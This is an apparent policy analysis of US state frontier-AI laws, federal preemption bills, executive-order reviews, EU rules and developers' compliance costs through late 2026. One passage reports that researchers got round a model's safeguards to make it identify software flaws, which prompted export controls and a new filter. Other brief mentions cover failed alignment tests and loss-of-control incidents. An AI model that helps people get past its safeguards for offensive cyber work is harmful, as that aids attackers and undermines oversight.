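California would argue that SB 53 asks for facts about a commercial product and the company's own procedures, and that governments have long required such facts from sellers of other products. A developer can describe its approach in its framework and explain why it considers the risk low. It doesn't have to endorse any view of how likely a catastrophe is. I expect California would find it easier to defend in court the requirement to disclose the transparency report's basic facts than the requirement to disclose risk assessments.

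Winning on First Amendment grounds might create a problem for supporters of a federal standard. The amendment binds Congress and the FCC as well as California, so a ruling that states can't compel risk reports would also threaten any federal law that required them.

The implied preemption argument has the least support, because Congress has not enacted a regulatory scheme for frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. That would change if Congress passed one. Bullock noted in December 2025 that companies could already challenge costly state laws on this ground without the Justice Department's help, and that he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state laws.

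### xAI's suit against California

A lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, is the best preview of a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argued that AB 2013 compels speech and takes its trade secrets, which the Constitution protects as property. It asked the court to block the law as unconstitutional "on its face", meaning in general and not just as applied to xAI.

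Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's data disclosure law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed, according to The American Bazaar. His decision did not settle whether the law is valid, and xAI appealed. In July 2026 California asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the attorney general calling the disclosures "classic commercial speech". The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

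SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge because it lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. AB 2013 is also vague, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that it doesn't specify how detailed its "high-level summary" must be. But SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge, because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgment, while a list of data sources is plainly factual. California could therefore win the AB 2013 appeal and still face a difficult case over SB 53.

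### Colorado's rewrite

The administration has had more effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. xAI sued to block it in 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional.

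The lawsuit probably hastened Colorado's retreat from the law, but many people in the state already wanted one. Governor Jared Polis had criticized the law since signing it, and he wanted to be rid of it enough to support federal preemption. In 2025, before the suit, the legislature had postponed the law's start date.

In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that Colorado's rules were at the center of the federal campaign even though the state had already repealed them. Arnold & Porter explains that the FTC also objects to the revised law, because it could still make AI companies liable when their customers use AI to discriminate.

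California is unlikely to follow Colorado's example. Its incoming governor wants stricter rules, and the equal protection argument does not obviously apply to a law about safety frameworks and incident reports. Colorado's law also applied to many ordinary businesses, so it had far more opponents than a law covering a handful of AI developers.

### No suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the validity of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued to block them. Potential challengers to the RAISE Act may be waiting until its duties begin in January, but SB 53 has been open to challenge all year.

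xAI's choices are telling here. It is one of the companies usually named as subject to frontier acts, it was willing to sue two states, and it attacked laws on training data and discrimination instead of SB 53. Perhaps its lawyers thought SB 53 harder to beat, or perhaps the company didn't want to be seen fighting a law about catastrophes. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 wasn't costing it enough to justify a lawsuit.

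Even a strong lawsuit would be slow to bring developers relief. AB 2013 is still in force more than eleven months after xAI sued over it. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model about every 45 days. At that pace, a developer would have released seven models since xAI sued and written a transparency report for each.

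## Congressional bills that would replace or keep state rules

A federal statute, unlike an executive order, could directly displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Members of Congress worked on several proposals to do so in 2026, and none has become law. The early ones would have stopped states from regulating frontier developers. The leading bills as of December would leave stricter state laws in force and give the federal government power to stop a model.

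### The White House framework and the June draft

The White House's March 2026 legislative framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, not a bill. It has seven pillars, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. Just Security reads it as displacing state reporting duties and adding only child safety obligations, so it would not give any official a new power to hold up a release over catastrophic risk.

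On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. It would also have preempted California's training-data law, AB 2013.

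In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. The draft also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

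The audits could have used up most of the money that preemption saved. On the rough figures used earlier, California's rules cost a large developer $5 million a year, New York's add $590,000, and Illinois's add about $1.6 million, for a total of about $7.2 million. One federal set of duties at California's cost, plus two audits at an invented price of $1 million each, would cost $7 million before any federal fee.

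None of these duties would have required developers to wait for permission before releasing a model. The draft included a federal testing program, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as voluntary.

Obernolte and Trahan defended preemption in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They credited the three states with "serious work" but argued that AI's risks cross state lines. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption. Tech Times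 reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the June draft's frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925. The bill's preemption was narrower than the draft's but had no expiry date.

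Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and of related test results and model characteristics;
- audits, assessments and verification by outsiders, where they relate to catastrophic risk;
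- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

These areas cover most of what the three state acts require, including published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports and the Illinois audit. The ownership statements that New York and Illinois require would probably be preempted too, because the second area includes registration as a condition of developing a model. California's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, since they concern how a company treats its employees.

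The bill may not override existing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the bill, wrote that it would take precedence over "new state laws", which could mean only laws passed after it. But the bill also stops states from *enforcing* such laws, and its sponsors promised developers a single national standard, so Congress probably meant to displace the existing acts as well. If a court decided that the bill covered only new laws, developers would have to obey both SB 53 and the federal act, and preemption would not reduce their compliance work for now.

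The bill could also leave a year-long gap between state and federal rules. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year after that to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027 and displaced SB 53, California could no longer enforce a developer's framework from that day, and the federal duty to have one would begin a year later.

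**Federal duties.** Once the federal duties began, they would be heavier than California's. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Threshold over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report at or before release; incident reports within 72 hours |
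| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also a safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fee, and quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers a handful of companies rather than startups. That is true of nearly all startups, but a frontier laboratory with $100 million in yearly revenue and a few billion dollars of investment would be a large developer under the bill. California gives such a company only the lighter duties,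 so preemption would increase its workload.

Illinois's auditors only check compliance, but the outside assessors in the federal system would also judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. The Commerce Department could also set minimum requirements for frameworks, while California leaves those requirements to developers.

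The FRONTIER Act would make more incidents reportable. Under the state acts, theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which Cal OES decided did not meet SB 53's threshold, would probably have qualified. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, or $30 million for a framework published 30 days late.

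**Power over releases.** The Secretary of Commerce, not the assessors, would have the power to stop a model. On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have the first 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order could add up to 90 days, for a total of 135, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released about three major models within 135 days.

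A developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the final order was issued. But the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would also limit informal federal blocks.

An ordinary launch could also be delayed, because attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction to enforce the transparency and registration duties. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

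Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption would never expire and that developers would still make the initial decision to release a risky model. But it credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

The clause would also have given developers little protection from the rules most likely to delay a model. California's November recommendations include independent testing, which falls within the second area. But Section 9(b) does not clearly cover an emergency shutdown order or a cap on recursive self-improvement, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers could still argue in court that such a law obstructs the federal scheme. The bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, such as those behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

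### The Senate draft of September

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account from two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. The draft would override state AI laws, but no text had been published, so it was unclear which duties it would remove.

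Its main federal requirement would be a duty of care, under which developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer can meet a disclosure rule by publishing a document, but it would be harder to know in advance whether a design was careful enough, so a cautious company might run extra tests before a launch.

The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators were still debating how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session at which members could have amended and voted on a bill. He said in September that he might hold one.

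### The bills that keep state rules

By December 4, all three proposals that the newsletter Transformer considered serious left stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had made AI safety more prominent, and California was preparing stricter rules that a federal ceiling might have blocked.

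In all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who tests the models and what happens before a release.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills. It relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July bill would have replaced state duties with federal ones. The revision would add federal duties without removing stricter state ones, which is a large change for developers.

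Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers must wait for approval before releasing an advanced model, even if no one has found a danger. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies.

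The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy and Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

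Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before release and before internal use. None of the three state acts requires a test before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

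The draft could also slow training itself. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation center, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, after Illinois's audits had begun.

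Who tests the models affects how well any of these systems would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, points out that a release gate depends on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep pace with new models. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If five laboratories each released a model every 45 days and each evaluation took one team four weeks, CAISI would need four teams. Three teams working without a break would fall slightly behind, and under a licensing law, models would then have to wait for evaluation.

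The table sets out the proposals and their status in early December 2026.

| Proposal | State duties displaced | Federal duties added | Could it hold up a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Frontier reporting duties | Child safety only | No | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Laws on model development, for three years | Frameworks, audits twice a year | Not by requiring approval | Discussion draft; its frontier rules became H.R. 9925 |
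| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | Similar duties, plus licensed assessors for the biggest developers | Yes, by emergency order or injunction | Pending in the House |
| Senate draft (September) | State AI laws; scope unclear | Duty of care | Yes, if judged unsafe | Under negotiation in September; no text published then |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No stronger state laws | Evaluations by independent organizations | Yes, if judged dangerous | Trahan's proposal, without Obernolte |
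| MONITOR Act (December) | No stronger state laws | Licensing and independent evaluations | Yes, every covered model needs approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | No stronger state laws | Government testing, safety standards, liability | Yes, if unsafe or below standard | Discussion draft |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the state laws' requirements into federal law and then preempt the states. The company would still have to publish a framework, describe its models and report incidents. It would save, at most, the added cost of complying with New York's and Illinois's laws on top of California's, roughly $2.2 million a year on the estimates above. OpenAI takes in that much in about 45 minutes, based on the revenue investors reported for spring 2026.

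Such a small saving on current paperwork suggests that OpenAI values preemption mainly as protection against future state rules, especially any that would require independent testing or let a state shut down a model.

Anthropic circulated a more detailed proposal, which Politico published on October 16 after it leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the proposal would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

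Anthropic's draft would also make it difficult for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The July FRONTIER Act does not include that restriction.

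Anthropic's earlier position was more favorable to the states. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year preemption "too blunt" and urged Congress to require developers to disclose their tests and risk plans, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The leaked draft would have kept disclosure and outside assessment but ended the state laws that require them.

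Both companies accept duties that take staff time but resist letting states add their own. Anthropic, in its draft, also resists giving officials discretion to stop a model. Delay can cost far more than compliance, which helps explain these positions. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a $50 billion company $190 million, enough to pay for 38 years of compliance at $5 million a year.

But Anthropic may fear arbitrary treatment more than delay. Hashim, a strong critic of the draft, calls it the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. This would fit with Amodei's call in September for an industry slowdown, since a company can accept a delay that binds all its competitors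 and still fear an order aimed only at itself.

The draft is also an opening position in a negotiation, so it may overstate what Anthropic would insist on. It included provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research that Hashim considered improvements on the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

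### What January changes

H.R. 9925 will expire if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

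When Democrats take control of the House that month, they will choose its committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Their control makes a law like the July FRONTIER Act less likely, because House Democrats rejected the June draft and Trahan has since abandoned ceiling preemption. It also makes hearings and votes on the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act more likely.

Passing a law will still be difficult. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has demanded one federal standard, could veto a bill that lets states keep their own rules. The September Senate draft would have overridden state laws, so the two chambers could also disagree about preemption, even if they agree on federal powers to block models.

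Supporters of preemption have one other option before January, which is to add it to the annual defense bill. House leaders failed to add it to last year's bill. The version that passed dealt instead with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As of early December 2026, no preemption clause for this year's bill appears to be public. If Congress finishes the bill without one, supporters will have to negotiate the next defense bill with a Democratic House.

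## What would still bind developers if the state laws were gone

If Congress attached a preemption clause to the defense bill and the three states could no longer enforce their frontier acts, developers would still have to do some of the same work. Federal reviews of new models, European law, their own safety policies and their customers would require it.

### The 30-day federal review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for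 up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with officials to choose those partners.

An earlier draft went further, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14.

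Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that 30 days is the maximum length of the federal review, and that federal testers could work alongside a company's own. Suppose a developer tests a model for six weeks before giving it to partners. If federal testers start on the same day and take the full 30 days, they finish 12 days early and cause no delay. But if they need the final version of the model, and the developer completes it only ten days before the planned release, the release is delayed by 20 days. The law firm Skadden's client alert *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their schedules should allow for the full 30 days.

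None of the three state acts gives officials access to an unreleased model, so no state duty closely matches this federal review. A developer could reuse some of the test results in its transparency report, but the federal review would take just as long without the state acts.

### How voluntary the review has been

The order does not authorize any licensing or preclearance requirement, but within a month of signing it, the Trump administration had restricted new flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

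Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. The directive did not give detailed reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

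The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

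On June 26, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would first release the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions from CAISI, which was evaluating the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it.

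| Model | Federal action | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls after release | June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export controls after release | June 12 to June 26, when some US organizations regained access | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview | June 26 to July 9 | 13 |

The 13 days may overstate how long the request delayed OpenAI, because the company also cited its own uncertainty about the model's cyber capabilities as a reason for a phased release. They could also understate the delay if talks with the government pushed back the preview itself. The 19 days are easier to attribute, because Fable 5 was already on sale and Anthropic wanted to keep selling it.

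Either figure is larger than the few days of delay per model that SB 53 might cause. The directive could also have slowed research inside Anthropic, since foreign employees lost access to the company's best models. No state act gives an official comparable power.

The June order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so its clause against licensing doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law. The export controls did not come from the order's review process. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

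A developer that declines a review breaks no law, but it knows the government can take a model offline within hours. OpenAI was also discussing a possible government ownership stake while officials reviewed GPT-5.6, which probably made it harder to refuse them. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), describes the order as "voluntary in form" with mandatory implications. That seems right, although no developer is publicly known to have refused, so nobody knows what would happen if one did.

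Cooperating didn't protect Anthropic from the directive either, which came three days after it launched Fable 5. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations.

Officials went beyond the order's procedure in OpenAI's case. The 30 days are supposed to come before trusted partners get a model, but OpenAI's restriction applied after partners had the model and before the public did. Officials approved access customer by customer, as Stan reported at the time. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. On July 18, more than a week after GPT-5.6's public release, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) still described the administration as choosing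 which companies could use new models.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on August 1. Two days later, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. A developer that hasn't read the review procedure can't plan its release dates around it. A new company can look up its duties under SB 53, but it may not learn how the federal review works until its model is nearly ready.

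The August framework does not appear to have caused any delay of known length. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, limited at first to businesses, but *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) links the model to OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Unless evidence of a federal request emerges, the restriction is best attributed to OpenAI's own standards.

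The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until the administration had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A developer that wants the British results before launch could have to delay its release, even if the American review finishes on time. Launching without those results would save time but leave the developer with less evidence that the model is safe.

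### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with Trump. The four-point accord focuses on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

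The accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, agreed the first ones with the six companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
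- **By January 31, 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These promises partly overlap with the state acts. The internal standards resemble parts of a safety framework, and the external auditor resembles the one Illinois will require from 2028. If one firm could do both jobs, blocking the Illinois act would save a developer much less than the price of a second audit. But a firm hired under the accord may not meet Illinois's rules on independence and expertise.

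The accord is much less demanding than the Illinois act. It sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and the companies have not promised to delay a release until they do. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and launch a model on January 2. If it later dropped the auditor, it would break its promise to the president but owe no fine under the accord, though it might still fear other consequences given what happened to Fable 5.

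### European law

Congress cannot preempt European law. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that developers offer in Europe, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to follow the act.

The EU's main documents overlap heavily with the states' requirements. CSIS compared them and found the same core duties in both, including a safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks. The EU rules are broader. They presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, poses systemic risk, and regulators can designate smaller models. They also cover more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

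Under the Code, a developer reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity. A company that operates in Europe therefore already needs staff who can investigate an incident quickly and write it up. If the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois disappeared, the company would have more time to report some incidents but would still have to do most of the work.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining developers. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties took effect. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum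 for one violation.

Without SB 53, OpenAI could delete the California parts of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its staff would still have to write and update the European parts.

European law is a weaker substitute for state law on disclosure and timing. Much of the material the Code requires goes to the EU's AI Office, while SB 53 makes developers publish a framework and a report on each model. A company could also release a model in the United States first and in Europe once the paperwork is ready. It would then still bear most of the compliance cost, but Europe's rules would not delay the American launch.

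### Company policies and customers

Developers also restrict themselves. OpenAI delayed training in August because of its own security standards, and it shelved GPT-6.1 because the model failed alignment tests. Losing SB 53 would remove the penalty for breaking a published framework, but the model would still fail those tests.

Developers would probably keep publishing system cards too, as they did for years before 2026. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes internal deployment, deception, and outside evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research, which is more than a bare transparency report requires. But SB 53 was in force when OpenAI published the card, so it doesn't show that the company would disclose as much without the law.

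Pressure from customers could replace some of the legal pressure. Banks, hospitals, defense contractors and federal agencies buy AI for sensitive work, and Tech Times suggests that a developer could gain credibility with them by cooperating with federal testing. But customers do not always want more safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's protections too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse had hurt it with customers. A developer that responded only to customers might therefore keep publishing system cards but loosen its filters.

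Insurers might also ask for audits or incident records before they cover a developer. I know of no public case in which an insurer's demands delayed a frontier model, so I wouldn't count on insurers to replace any state duty.

The table matches the state duties to what would remain.

| State duty | Federal review and accord | EU rules | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Internal control standards by January 31, 2027 | Framework for the AI Office | Published safety policy |
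| Transparency report | Access to the model, with no public report | Model report to the AI Office | System card |
| Internal-use risk summary | Internal safety team | Partly, through risk assessments | Sometimes part of the system card |
| Incident report | Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks | Report within two to 15 days | Voluntary disclosure |
| Illinois audit | External auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Outside evaluation of some models | Outside tests chosen by the company |
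| Whistleblower protections | None | Protections in the Code | Internal policies |
| Ownership statement and state fees | None | None | None |

On the rough figures used earlier, the three state acts cost a large developer about $7.2 million a year. If European rules and its own policies still required eight of its ten compliance employees, the developer would keep spending $4 million of that and save $3.2 million without the acts. If it also paid $1 million a year for an auditor under the accord, the saving would fall to $2.2 million.

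### Four ways to change the state laws

The next table compares four possible changes with the position in early December 2026. It assumes that federal reviews and European rules stay the same, except where a new federal statute adds duties. "E" marks an entry based mainly on legal texts or recorded events, and "I" marks an inference.

| Case | Training | Release timing | Compliance cost for a large developer | Disclosure |
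|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rules | Almost no change (E) | Zero to a few days sooner (I) | $2–3 million a year less (I) | State reports end (E); companies may publish less (I) |
| Ceiling preemption with federal duties | No change, unless federal officials suspend a model (I) | From a few days sooner to weeks later (I) | Roughly the same (I) | Similar material under federal rules (E) |
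| Floor preemption | No change or slower (I) | No change or later (I) | Higher (I) | The same or more (E) |
| Litigation under executive orders alone | No change so far (E) | No change so far (E) | No saving so far (E); legal costs may rise (I) | No change so far (E); risk reports could end if a court rejects them (I) |

A moratorium on state AI laws would change disclosure much more than speed. California's Office of Emergency Services would stop receiving incident reports and summaries of internal use, and a company could stop publishing its framework without breaking any American law. The evidence on speed is strongest for training, because the state acts put few conditions on training runs. The estimate for release is an inference, because nobody has measured how long the transparency report delays a model.

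Ceiling preemption through a bill like the July FRONTIER Act would keep most of the paperwork, so models would come out at most a few days sooner. A required 30-day review that didn't overlap with other testing would delay them by many times that long.

Under floor preemption, developers could save some duplicate work only if the states accepted a federal standard in place of their own. Otherwise, developers would follow both the state rules and whatever Congress added.

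Trump's December 2025 order has apparently not yet led to a suit against SB 53. If a court later ruled against the required risk reports, the main effect would be less disclosure. Developers might also save a few days of writing, but they would still test their models for their own reasons and perhaps for CAISI.

### Blocking stricter rules before they pass

The best argument that preemption would speed up developers is that a moratorium passed now would block future state laws before they could delay any models. California's next governor wants rules that could include independent tests before release, and other states could copy them.

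Preemption would save the most time if state and federal tests had to run one after the other. Suppose California required a 28-day test and the federal review took 30 days. The developer would wait 58 days, and preempting California's test would cut that to 30. If the two could run at the same time, preemption would save no time, because the federal review would still take 30 days.

A developer could compare the two risks like this:

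*expected days saved = current state delay + (chance of a future state wait × its length) − (chance of an added federal wait × its length)*

Suppose the current laws delay each model by two days, and there is a 30 percent chance that states would later add a 28-day wait. Preemption with no new federal duties would save an expected 10.4 days per model. That is about a quarter of the 45-day gap between major releases in early 2026.

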